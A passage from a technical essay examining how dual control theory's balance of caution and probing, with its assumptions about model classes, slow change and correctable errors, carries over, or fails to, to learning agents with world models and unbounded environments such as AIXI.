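# Where the dual-control analogy breaks down for agents in open-ended worlds

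## How a dual controller balances caution and probing

Dual control is the branch of control theory concerned with steering a system whose behaviour the controller does not fully know. The controller must bring the system to a required condition while learning from its responses what the inputs do. These jobs conflict because the controller learns little from inputs that keep the system quiet and tends to disturb it with inputs that reveal a lot. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum posed the problem in 1960. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and the plants they work with are mostly industrial. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) surveyed the wider field of control under uncertainty, with examples such as paper machines, a pilot distillation plant and the autopilots of supertankers.

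Machine learning has the same problem under another name. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, identify dual control with Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which a program holds probabilities over the ways its environment might work and plans with an eye to how its actions will change those probabilities. Dual control is therefore an obvious model for an AI agent that has to act in surroundings it does not yet understand. The agent should go carefully where it is unsure, and it should also try things out. For a plant with a few unknown numbers, that advice has exact mathematics behind it. Whether it holds for an agent at large among files, markets and people depends on what the mathematics assumes. (Two recent benchmarks for conversational agents, by Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, and *MM-tau-p²* (2026), use "dual control"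 for something different: a user and an agent who both act on one system.)

### Planning over the plant and the beliefs

Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal closed-loop controller, which uses measurements of the output to choose the input. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) gave the optimal algorithm in general form. *Theory of dual control* (1961) treated two cases, stabilising a linear plant under a mean-square error criterion and automatically searching for the lowest output of a plant with a parabolic response. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described the control signal as a combination of trial actions "of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the plant to the required state. The plant receives only one signal, so each input is partly a trial action and partly a directive one.

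An ordinary state describes the plant's condition, such as a ship's heading and rate of turn. Feldbaum added the plant's unknown parameters to the state, which determine how the plant responds to an input. The controller has only probabilities for these parameters, so it has to plan over both the plant's condition and its own current beliefs. Åström's survey calls the probability distribution that carries this information the hyperstate. When the beliefs are Gaussian, their means, variances and covariances describe them completely.

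An input moves the hyperstate in two ways. It changes the plant's condition, and it changes how much the next measurement will teach. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, use Feldbaum's term for this, the dual effect. Write h for the hyperstate, u for the input, and V(h, t) for the lowest expected cost from time t to the end of the run. The Bellman equation, the standard recursion of dynamic programming, is then

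V(h, t) = min over u of E[ loss(t) + V(h′, t + 1) | h, u ]

where h′ is the hyperstate after the next measurement. In words: for each possible input, take the expected immediate loss, add the best achievable cost from the hyperstate that will follow, average over the measurements that might come in, and pick the input with the smallest total. Curiosity gets no term of its own. Information has value only because better beliefs at t + 1 permit smaller losses later, and that value is already inside V(h′, t + 1).

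The equation is easy to write down but almost always too hard to solve. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, likewise noted that the solution is straightforward to characterise but takes heavy numerical work to find. One reason is that the joint system of plant and beliefs is nonlinear even when the plant is linear, because Bayesian updating is nonlinear. Klenske and Hennig work through the simplest interesting case, a scalar linear plant with one uncertain gain and two steps to run. Even there, the best second input is a ratio of polynomials in quantities that the first input will determine, the expectation over this ratio has no closed form, and the degree of the polynomials rises with each further step.

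The other difficulty is storage, since V needs a value for every possible hyperstate. A Gaussian belief about six unknown parameters has 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, and a table with ten grid points for each of those 27 numbers would have 10²⁷ entries. Åström called this difficulty the main reason the intense interest in nonlinear stochastic control in the 1960s had ended in despair. Faster computers have not changed the situation much. Ritschel (2026), in the university lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, still gives the curse of dimensionality as the reason engineers settle for something suboptimal.

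### Three controllers on one small plant

A very small plant shows what they settle for. Let the output be

y = b u + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and the target for y is 1. The gain b is unknown. The controller's belief about it is Gaussian with mean m and variance p. This plant has no memory, so its hyperstate consists of m and p alone. The loss at each step is the squared miss, (y − 1)², and its expected value for an input u works out as

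(m u − 1)² + p u² + 1.

The first term is the error the controller would expect if its estimate of b were exact. The second comes from uncertainty about b and grows with the size of the input. The final 1 is the noise, which the controller cannot reduce.

A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its current estimates were exactly right. It drops the second term and chooses u = 1/m. A cautious controller keeps that term, and setting the derivative to zero gives u = m/(m² + p). With p = 0 the two agree. As p grows the cautious input shrinks. Neither controller looks past the current step. A dual controller does, and for that it needs to know in advance what an input will do to its uncertainty. For this plant the answer is simple:

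new variance = p / (1 + u² p).

Only the size of the input matters. A zero input teaches nothing, and a large one pins the gain down at once.

Now suppose m = 0.1 and p = 1. The controller's belief about b is so uncertain that it gives a probability of about 46 per cent that b is negative, which would make the input work backwards. The certainty-equivalent input is 1/0.1 = 10 and the cautious input is 0.1/1.01, or about 0.099. The table compares them with some alternatives.

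| Input | Expected loss at this step | Variance of the gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.099 (cautious) | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.29 (best first input with two steps to run) | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| 3 (a deliberate probe) | 10.49 | 0.10 |
| 10 (certainty-equivalent) | 101 | 0.01 |

The certainty-equivalent controller learns a great deal here, but only by accident, and its expected loss is fifty times that of doing nothing. If the estimate had been 10 with the same variance, the same rule would have chosen an input of 0.1 and learned almost nothing. Klenske and Hennig describe the usual symptom as large overshoots at the start of a run or after the plant's parameters change.

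The cautious controller has the opposite problem. Its input is so small that the variance falls only from 1 to 0.99. The estimate is about as uncertain at the next step, so the controller again chooses a small input. Control engineers call this loop turn-off. Noise can make it worse. One reading at an input of 0.099 typically moves the estimate by about 0.1, which is as large as the estimate, and if the move is towards zero, the next input is even smaller. If m is exactly 0, the input is zero and stays zero. Ritschel's lecture warns that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small, and recommends the cautious law only for plants whose parameters are constant or nearly constant.

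The cautious law is optimal on the last step of a run, because no later step can use the information gained. The mistake is to use it at every step. With two steps left, the controller can choose its first input by working backwards. It will act cautiously at the second step, where its expected loss will be 1 + p₁/(m₁² + p₁), with m₁ and p₁ the mean and variance of its belief at that point. The value of m₁ is not available at the first step, but its distribution is (mean m, variance p − p₁), so the controller can average the loss over it. For m = 0.1 and p = 1, a numerical calculation gives a best first input of about 0.29, three times the cautious value.

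The reduction is only about 0.02 on a total of nearly 4. Over a longer run, a larger probe can be worthwhile. An input of 3 adds 8.5 to the expected loss at the first step, compared with the cautious input, but it cuts the variance to 0.1. The avoidable part of the expected loss at each later step then drops from about 0.98 to about 0.33. Ignoring whatever either controller learns afterwards, these reductions offset the extra first-step loss in roughly thirteen steps. The right amount of probing therefore depends on how long the controller can use what it learns.

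Bar-Shalom and Tse ran a comparison of this kind on seven versions of a two-period plant with memory. They estimated the optimal first input by simulating each candidate 10,000 times. In the version where the prior mean of the gain was zero, four controllers chose an input of 0, at an average cost of 24.10: the certainty-equivalent controller, one that allowed for uncertainty but not for future measurements, and two learning algorithms from earlier work. The optimal choice was to probe with an input of 1.67, which lowered the cost to 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own approximate dual controller probed more than was optimal, with an input of 2.40, but still lowered the cost to 18.70.

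In five of the seven versions, the controller that ignored future measurements came within half a per cent of the optimum, and the more elaborate algorithms sometimes did worse. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, because inputs chosen purely for control were large enough to yield information as well. Deliberate probing helped when ordinary control would have yielded no information.

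Their approximation also shows the opposing effects of caution and probing, because it splits the expected cost into a deterministic part, a caution part and a probing part. In the version they plot, the caution part rises with the first input, since a large input through a poorly known gain makes the outcome more uncertain. The probing part falls, since a large input gives better estimates for the next period. The deterministic part alone is lowest at an input of 2.53, but the sum of all three is lowest at 1.33, so caution outweighs probing in this case.

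### Repairs for turn-off

Engineers can't compute the exact solution, so they modify the cautious controller. Wittenmark notes in *Adaptive dual control* (2002) that many approximate dual controllers add some form of active probing to this controller. Ritschel's lecture describes the usual modifications.

The crudest method is to set a minimum input. When the cautious law gives an input smaller in magnitude than a chosen floor, the controller applies the floor with the same sign. On the small plant, a floor of 0.5 would halve the variance in four steps and add about 0.16 to the expected loss on the first step. Ritschel points out that this perturbs the plant when turn-off happens but does not prevent turn-off. A related method limits the uncertainty itself by requiring inputs that keep the variance below a ceiling.

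Another patch is to add a bonus for information. The controller still looks only one step ahead, but its loss now includes the variance that will remain after that step, multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 4, the best input on the small plant rises from 0.099 to about 1.05. The altered loss also has a second local minimum near −0.94, because a push in either direction reveals the gain. This illustrates Ritschel's warning that such losses can have several minima and need a numerical search. An engineer has to guess the weight, whereas in the Bellman equation the value of information follows from future losses.

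Adding a test signal is the patch most visible in real plants. The controller computes its ordinary input and, either all the time or at selected moments, adds a perturbation, often a pseudo-random sequence that switches between two levels. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, describes a related industrial device, the auto-tuner. In tuning mode, a relay replaces the regulator and makes the plant oscillate. The period and size of the oscillation are enough to set the regulator, which then takes over again. The relay can adjust its own strength so that the output swings by no more than a given percentage of its permitted range. In the version that stores its settings for later use, the operator decides when to tune.

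One approximation stays closer to the Bellman equation. Tse and Bar-Shalom's 1973 method, which Klenske and Hennig revived for modern regression models, computes the path the plant would take if the estimates were right. It then expands the cost around that path, including the effect of future measurements, and searches for the best current input. Looking ahead in this way is computationally demanding. Bar-Shalom and Tse reported about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 for a run of twenty periods with three state variables and six unknown parameters.

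### Why probing is cheap in linear systems

Surprisingly, results from around 2019 showed that crude probing is about as good as any method can be for one important family of plants, the linear-quadratic regulator. In this family, the next state is A times the current state plus B times the input plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in state and input. The learner does not know the matrices A and B. Its regret over T steps is its total cost minus that of the best linear controller for the true A and B.

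A dual controller has to do some probing. In the scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise, the feedback rule u = k x gives x(t+1) = (a + b k) x(t) + noise, so the controller can estimate the sum a + b k but not a and b individually. If it settles on one rule, it stops learning about the alternatives. Adding a little random noise to the input lets it estimate both parameters.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses the loss from that noise for a certainty-equivalent controller with added test noise of variance s. The noise disturbs the plant, which adds a loss proportional to s at each step and to Ts over a run of T steps. The remaining estimation error also makes the feedback rule slightly wrong, but the paper's central result is that this adds a loss proportional only to the square of the error. The loss varies smoothly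 and is lowest at the best rule, so a small change to that rule hardly raises it. The small plant behaves in the same way. If b is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the certainty-equivalent input gives an average output of 0.91 and an excess loss of 0.008. With an estimate of 1.05, the excess loss is 0.002, so halving the error reduces the excess loss to about a quarter.

After T steps of test noise the squared estimation error is of order 1/(s T). Multiplied by T steps it contributes 1/s, so that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

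regret ≈ 1/s + T s.

More noise reduces the first term and increases the second. They balance at s = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T. For T = 10,000, the noise variance is 0.01 and the total regret is about 200, or 0.02 per step, and the regret per step keeps falling as the run gets longer. This rate depends on the first term being quadratic in the estimation error. An earlier robust controller, designed by Dean and colleagues to tolerate modelling error, had a guarantee that was only linear in that error, so balancing the terms gave regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, that is 10,000 rather than the 1,000 given by the √T rate, ignoring constants.

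Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than √T, which disproved a conjecture that logarithmic regret might be possible. The full rate is √(d_u² d_x T), where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of state variables, and certainty-equivalent control with added noise achieves it. Planning the probes more cleverly could improve the constants but little else.

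Simchowitz and Foster note that the same method of acting on the current estimate and adding random deviations does not always explore efficiently. In reinforcement learning problems with discrete states, it can take time that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The guarantee also depends on what is known at the start. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm takes as input a controller already known to stabilise the plant, and it goes through a burn-in period before relying on controllers it computes itself. Mania and colleagues likewise need the initial estimation error to be small, and the certainty-equivalent controller needs a much smaller error than Dean and colleagues' robust one. Mania's group thinks robustness is worth its drawbacks when uncertainty is moderate.

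A plant that accumulates its input, x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), shows most clearly how much this condition presupposes. The rule u = −k x stabilises it only if b k lies between 0 and 2. If k has the wrong sign, every correction pushes the state further from its target. Having a stabilising controller for this plant therefore means knowing the sign of b and a bound on its size, which the controller with m = 0.1 and p = 1 did not know. Åström regularly uses this plant, with the sign of b unknown, as an example of one that no constant-gain feedback can handle. The √T result and the turn-off problem concern different stages of learning. Probing adds little loss once the controller knows enough to be safe, but the theorem does not cover how the controller learns that much.

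### The principle, the recipes and what they assume

Klenske and Hennig remark that the meaning of "dual control" has drifted over the decades, and that people now use the term both for the idea of optimal exploration and for methods that only approximate it. The dual-control principle is to minimise total expected cost, counting how each action changes later estimates. It does not require linear plants or Gaussian beliefs. The methods engineers have built on it include the cautious law, the minimum input, the information bonus, and test noise of variance 1/√T. Each works because of particular features of the plants it was made for, so its failure elsewhere would not count against the principle.

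The principle still depends on assumptions, because the controller takes the expectation over its own hypotheses and measures cost with its own loss function. The calculations above assumed the following.

- The true system is in the model class, the set of hypotheses that the learner is able to consider. In the small plant, an input of 10 brings the variance down to 0.01 whatever the reading turns out to be. The formula would report the same confidence if the output were not proportional to the input at all.

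- The unknown parameters are few, and actions inform about them jointly. Test noise on a linear plant teaches something about A and B wherever the state happens to be (provided it excites every direction). Finding out what is behind one door usually says nothing about the next.

- Change is slow. The variance p never goes up in the example, so a reading from a thousand steps ago counts as much as the latest one.

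- Errors can be corrected at bounded cost. The certainty-equivalent input of 10 is expensive, but the next step starts with the same plant and a better estimate. The stabilising controller plays this part in the √T results.

- The loss counts everything a probe does. Here (y − 1)² is the whole of it. Wear on a valve, or spoiled product further down the line, would be free.

- The system does not react to being studied, and nobody's permission is needed. The gain b is the same number whether or not the controller tests it, and b has no objection to an input of 3. On a factory floor the question of permission does come up, but the operator who switches on the auto-tuner has answered it before the first oscillation.

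## When the real system is not among the models considered

The assumption of a correct model class failed in control engineering long before anyone wanted dual control for AI agents. Around 1980 several groups proved that adaptive controllers, which adjust their settings from measurements, would keep a plant stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's order and knew its relative degree, roughly the number of lags between input and output. Real plants always have additional fast dynamics that the model leaves out, so the true system is not in the model class. This is called misspecification. Unless the prior covers all computable environments, more data cannot correct it, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability that starts at zero.

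The control theorist Brian Anderson reviewed the resulting problems in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005). One of them, bursting, can happen even when the model class is right, and understanding it makes the others easier to follow.

### Bursting

Anderson's example is a first-order plant,

dy/dt = −c y + b u,

with b and c unknown. Hold the input u constant and the output settles at (b/c) u, so a constant input reveals only the ratio b/c. Suppose that b and c are both 1. An input of 1 then gives an output of 1, but so would b = c = 3. Even b = c = −0.5 fits. Those values describe a plant that runs away when left alone and whose input works backwards, yet an output of 1 is a resting point for it too.

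Now suppose a certainty-equivalent adaptive controller runs the plant. It is designed to make disturbances die out at a rate of 2, so it adds feedback of −k y to a constant command, with k chosen to make c + b k equal 2. With correct estimates, k is 1. The loop settles and every signal becomes constant. The controller discounts old readings to follow slow changes in the plant, so the early transients that distinguished b from c gradually drop out of the estimates. Noise then moves the two estimates along the line on which their ratio is 1, and nothing corrects this drift because every point on the line predicts the same output.

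If both estimates drift down to 0.1, the controller sets k to 19, which may destabilize a plant with some lag that the model omits. If they reach −0.5 (an estimator that updates in steps can jump over zero), k becomes −5. The real loop then has c + b k = 1 − 5 = −4, and disturbances grow like e^(4t).

The growing signal varies enough to supply the missing data. The estimator can now separate b from c, so both estimates and k return to about 1 and the loop settles. Then the drift begins again. Engineers call this pattern of long quiet stretches and sudden instability bursting. As in turn-off, a quiet plant gives the estimator too little data, but here the controller eventually acts violently instead of hardly acting at all.

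### How much variation the input needs

The obvious remedy is to keep varying the input. In a 2020 lecture, Åström gives the standard condition for how much variation is enough. Let R(k) be the long-run average of u(t)u(t − k), where u(t) is the input at time t, and build an n-by-n matrix with R(i − j) in row i and column j. The input is persistently exciting of order n if this matrix is positive definite, which means no fixed weighted sum of n successive inputs is always zero.

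A constant input of 1 has R(0) = R(1) = 1, so the two-by-two matrix has determinant 1 − 1 = 0 and the input is exciting of order one only. For a sinusoid of frequency ω and amplitude 1, sampled at intervals h, the determinant is ¼ sin²(ωh). This is positive at any ordinary sampling rate, so a single sinusoid is exciting of order two. Each frequency provides two numbers, the size of the response and its delay, so estimating two unknown parameters requires one frequency and estimating six requires three.

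### The Rohrs dispute

Extra frequencies can destabilize the control loop, even though by that count they can only help. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, began showing this in conference papers in 1980. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues published the full argument in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

In engineers' notation, Anderson's plant is b/(s + c). Rohrs's simulated plant combined a main part of this form, 2/(s + 1), with fast, well-damped dynamics, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which the design of its two-gain adaptive controller ignored. For slow inputs, the extra factor is close to 1, so the first-order model is good. At 16.1 radians per second, the whole plant lags by half a cycle, so its output is an inverted copy of the input at about 0.06 times the size. A first-order plant with positive b and c never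 lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, so no such model can fit this response.

Rohrs and colleagues fed the controller the reference signal 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. A constant plus a sinusoid is persistently exciting of order three, which is more than the controller's two gains require. The output and the gains grew steadily until the loop became unstable. With 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8.0t, whose sinusoid is slightly larger and has about half the frequency, the system settled.

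The adjustment rule causes this because it changes each gain at a rate proportional to the output error times one of the controller's signals. If the error and the signal contain the same frequency, with amplitudes A and B and a phase difference φ, their product averages ½AB cos φ, so the gain keeps moving in one direction. In the stability proofs this movement reduces the error, but at 16.1 radians per second the plant reverses the sign of the correction and the error grows.

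Disturbances did similar damage. With a constant reference of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t on the output, the output seemed to have settled while one gain drifted, and eventually the loop became unstable. Reducing the disturbance only delayed the instability. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance, so halving the disturbance makes the delay four times as long. None of the systems analysed with a constant reference withstood a sinusoidal disturbance at any frequency tried.

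Rohrs's group concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only where they could fall back on a known stable controller or another safeguard. The group thought strong probing signals might be the only way to overcome the drift, but warned against treating excitation as a cure-all, because the inputs that destabilised their loops already passed the usual test for excitation.

In a commentary that the journal printed after Rohrs and colleagues' paper, Åström accepted the simulations but offered another diagnosis. A constant reference is exciting of order one, so two gains can drift along a curve, much as in bursting, until they are large enough to set off the neglected dynamics. A sinusoid prevents this if its frequency is low enough for the model to be good and its amplitude is large enough to overcome noise and high-frequency inputs. Where the engineer cannot choose the reference,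 Åström advised monitoring the excitation. If it is poor, the controller should add perturbations, "as suggested by dual control theory", or stop adapting. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Two decades later, Anderson similarly replied that engineers should test the plant where some member of the model class can fit it.

This advice works, but it depends on knowing where the model is good, which a dual controller cannot determine from within its model class. If all its hypotheses are first-order, it treats a reading at 16.1 radians per second as evidence about b and c, and may accept worse control to get it. The engineer who keeps the test signal slow is using knowledge that is not in the Bellman equation. The 1985 exchange also did not settle how much neglected dynamics an adaptive loop can tolerate. A much later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of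 unmodeled dynamics*, still described practically meaningful stability margins as an open problem, and offered a solution for one class of linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

### A model that is good for one controller only

A model that fits the data well can still fail when the controller changes. For example, the model might be 1/(s + 1) when the real plant is 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), which has a second lag ten times faster than the first. The controller multiplies the difference between command and output by a fixed gain. The table gives the response to a command that steps from 0 to 1.

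| Gain | Final output, both plants | Peak output, model | Peak output, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.56 |

A low gain hardly excites the real plant's extra lag. With a gain of 1, the two outputs never differ by more than about 0.06, and an engineer would reasonably call the model excellent. With a gain of 100, the model predicts a quick, smooth rise to 0.99, but the real output shoots up to 1.56 and oscillates before settling at 0.99. If the real plant had a second extra lag of the same size, any gain above about 24 would make it unstable.

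Control theory can say how far to trust a model in this position, because it has a useful distance between linear plants, the ν-gap, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in the 1990s. At each frequency, compute

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the responses of the two plants, and take the largest value over all frequencies. (A side condition, which this pair meets, rules out some cases.) The loop formed by a plant P and a controller C has a stability margin on the same scale, the smallest value of |1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |C|²)). A controller that stabilises P₁ is certain to stabilise P₂ as well if the distance between them is smaller than the margin.

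For this pair the distance is about 0.085. The model's loop has a margin of 0.71 at gain 1, 0.10 at gain 10 and 0.01 at gain 100, so the guarantee holds at gains 1 and 10 but stops applying well before gain 100.

One remedy Anderson describes, which builds on this kind of calculation, is to change the controller in small steps and check each before taking the next. The real plant is unknown, but the engineer knows both the present controller and the proposed one, and can estimate the margin of the running loop from measurements. The theorem also holds with plants and controllers exchanged, so a new controller is safe if its distance from the present one is below that margin. On the real plant above, the margin at gain 1 is about 0.67, which allows a move to gain 10, at a distance of 0.63, but not straight to gain 100, at 0.70. At gain 10 the output overshoots by 14 per cent, which a first-order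 model cannot reproduce, so the engineer learns about the missing lag while the overshoot is still mild.

Another design keeps a bank of candidate models, each with its own controller, and switches to the controller whose model best fits recent data. This is risky because, as the two-plant example shows, the model that fits best under the old controller may be a poor one under the new. Safe switching therefore lets the supervisor switch only to a controller that can be judged safe on the present evidence. Anderson also wants the algorithm to raise a flag when no permitted controller can produce the response the designer requested from the real plant. Without such a flag, the algorithm will keep adjusting gains to try to achieve that response.

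### World models learned under one policy

Many AI agents plan with a world model, a learned program that predicts the results of an action. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, plays the role of the controller, and the two-plant problem returns. *Deep SPI* (2025) describes this as the out-of-trajectory problem, in which the data come from an old policy and only the model's average accuracy on those data is assured. If the old policy took some action once in a thousand visits to a state, a gross error about that action barely affects the training loss. A planner that relies on the model may then take that action on every visit.

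Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, measured this error directly. They trained world models on recordings of an expert pursuing one goal and tested them on recordings of behaviour aimed at another, under the same physics. In Push-T, one of the four base tasks, the expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Its variants included going round the block without touching it (Avoid-T) and pushing it away from the target (Anti-goal). Statistical checks confirmed that each position, angle and action in the new recordings was individually familiar from training, so only the combinations were new or rare.

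Some models worked from images, but three received the true physical state, so errors of vision could not explain any failure by those three. The table gives their prediction error over five time steps, divided by each model's error on the task it was trained for.

| Test task | Transformer, action modulates each layer | Transformer, action joined to input | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-T | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
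| Avoid-Peg (move the arm round a box) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Anti-goal | 52 | 13 | 20 |
| Extract-Peg (pull out a peg after training on insertion) | 54 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Cube-Diagonal (grip a cube by opposite edges) | 940 | 1,026 | 0.6 |

Tasks with free movement mostly caused little trouble, though the two transformers' errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold on one that involved moving a gripper about without handling the cube. Tasks that required contact with an object caused much more trouble. The largest ratios need some care because the transformers' errors on the home task were tiny. Multiplying each model's ratio by its home-task error gives errors on Cube-Diagonal of about 0.05 for both transformers and 0.03 for the generative model. The generative model's ratio of 0.6 doesn't show robustness, because its error was already about 0.05 on the home task. The transformers had been around a thousand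 times more accurate there, but lost that advantage under the new behaviour.

Nam and colleagues' explanation is that if the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the next state well while ignoring the action it receives. They held the state fixed, fed an image-based model a range of actions, and found that its internal predictions changed less in regions where the goal had tightly constrained the expert. A Push-T expert far from the block always heads towards it, so the model partly learns that agents head towards blocks. Control engineers know this mistake from feedback loops. Åström's lecture points out that when disturbances drive the loop and the reference is zero, fitting a plant model to input and output recovers the negative inverse of the controller.

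Strictly, this need not be misspecification. A large network may well be able to represent the true dynamics, and the trouble may be, as in bursting, that the data do not pick them out. The difference matters, because more data can repair the second fault and not the first. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, give some evidence that missing data were the main trouble in their 31 simulated tasks. One agent learned by acting. A second agent trained on exactly the same data in the same order, but from different initial weights and without acting itself. Its scores were commonly lower, and its world model made larger errors on the paths that its own policy took. (Part of the fault lay in the policy, since the gap often remained when the second agent borrowed the first one's world model.)

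The repair needed little new data. Chen and colleagues took an agent trained on the full stored data and regularly compared its world model's error on fresh runs with its error on the stored data. Whenever the ratio of fresh to stored error exceeded 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 steps of its own experience. These additions averaged less than 6 per cent of the stored total and brought performance back to about the level of the agent that had learned by acting. This is close to Åström's advice to monitor data quality and perturb the system only when the data are poor. The results also support deliberate exploration, within limits. Agents trained only on exploratory data did worse on two hard tasks than agents trained on task data, but a mixture could do better than either.

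The check before a change of controller does not carry over to open-ended worlds. The ν-gap works because a linear plant's response to any input is the sum of its responses to sinusoids, so measurements under one controller determine what the plant will do under every other. A world of doors, files and cubes has no comparable property. If a model's transition probabilities are within ε of the truth for every state and action, its forecast of any policy's total reward over H steps is off by at most about εH² (with rewards between 0 and 1). But data from one policy cannot establish that the model is this accurate for every state and action.

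The measures of model error that people can compute are poor guides to whether an agent will choose well. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which an arbitrarily small model error reverses the ranking of two actions, though the loss from choosing wrongly is equally small. Its companion case is a bigger problem for using model error as a warning. A model can be completely wrong about the next state, because it always mistakes a detail that doesn't affect reward, and still value every action correctly. In the experiments in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), prediction error also correlated poorly with planning success, and the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped even under strong shifts in the data. *WorldGym* (2025) is more encouraging. Its world model overestimated the value of unfamiliar robot policies at every level of added noise but still ranked them correctly.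 That may be enough for choosing among the policies, but it would not be enough for deciding whether the best one is safe to run.

Agents can still change policy in small steps, and some training methods keep the new policy close to the one that gathered the data. But closeness in action probabilities is a weak guarantee. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of departing from the old one at each step has a 63 per cent chance of departing at least once in 100 steps, and a single departure can lead somewhere the model has never seen. The test used by Chen and colleagues would detect this only after the agent had run the new policy in the real environment, whereas an engineer can use the ν-gap to reject a gain of 100 without applying it.

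## When the range of possible environments has no bound

The obvious cure for misspecification is to widen the model class. An agent in an open-ended world would need a very wide class, probably with infinitely many hypotheses, but having infinitely many isn't what makes learning hard. The gain b in the small plant y = b u + noise could be any real number, and one large input was still enough to estimate it accurately, because each reading is evidence about every possible value. An output near 6 at an input of 3 favours a gain of about 2 and counts against values far from 2, such as −1, 0.5 and 10.

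A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes. Each failed code rules out only itself, so finding the right one takes about 5,000 tries on average. Even after 5,000 failures, the remaining codes are still equally likely. If the lock showed whether each try was too high or too low, 14 tries would always be enough. The number of hypotheses is the same in both cases, but a try on the ordinary lock reveals almost nothing about the other codes.

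### Measuring shared structure

Learning theorists measure this with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Suppose a learner tries actions one after another. An action can still surprise the learner if two hypotheses agree, within some tolerance, on every action tried so far but disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest possible sequence in which every action can still surprise the learner when it is tried. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) describes it as controlling how long uncertainty can persist along a trajectory of actions.

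The run is short for the unknown gain. Two values of b that differ by δ predict outputs that differ by δu, so a new input can be surprising only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs. Each surprising input at least doubles that sum, so a limit on the size of the inputs keeps the number of surprises small. If the gain lies between −1 and 1, the inputs are no larger than 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, there can be at most 17. For linear functions in general, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters and only logarithmically with the precision required. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses this result to limit how often its algorithm has to revise its hypotheses. For the lock, by contrast, the dimension is 9,999.

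*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the eluder dimension to bound the regret of an optimistic algorithm, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis the data still allow. The bound depends on the size of the hypothesis set only through its logarithm. But the eluder dimension is a worst-case measure and can be too pessimistic, so a high value suggests that learning may be slow but does not prove it. The dimension is exponentially large even for a single ReLU neuron, a standard unit of neural networks that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, yet a different algorithm can learn that class faster than the bound suggests.

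With no limit on the possible environments, a reward could be locked behind an action sequence of any length. For any finite sequence the agent has not yet tried, some computable environment behaves exactly like the agent's own world until the agent performs that sequence, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can get evidence against that environment only by trying the sequence, and there are always more sequences to try.

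### An exact Bayesian can stop exploring

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent for this class, called AIXI. It gives every computable environment a positive prior probability, which is larger the shorter the program that computes the environment. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward, taking into account everything it might learn on the way. This is the dual-control principle with rewards in place of costs. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what the principle recommends when computing power is no obstacle and the model class leaves out almost nothing. (It does leave out a world that contains a second AIXI, since that world is not computable.)

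Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a simplified case in which the agent has a safe action that gives a reward of ½ at every step and a risky action that gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability ½ to the risky action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, which is ¼ for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the values are scaled so that a constant reward of ½ has a value of 0.5.

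Always taking the safe action is therefore worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once at step 0, and returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

An optimal agent therefore has to explore at some early point. Now suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This eliminates every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. A further try, at whatever time, is worth at most

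102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This figure is an upper bound, because it is based on the maximum reward in every case where the action will ever yield any. It is still below 0.5, so the agent never tries the action again. The expected loss from trying is about ten times the most the agent could expect to gain. If the risky action starts to yield reward at step 101, the agent will collect only half the available reward from then on.

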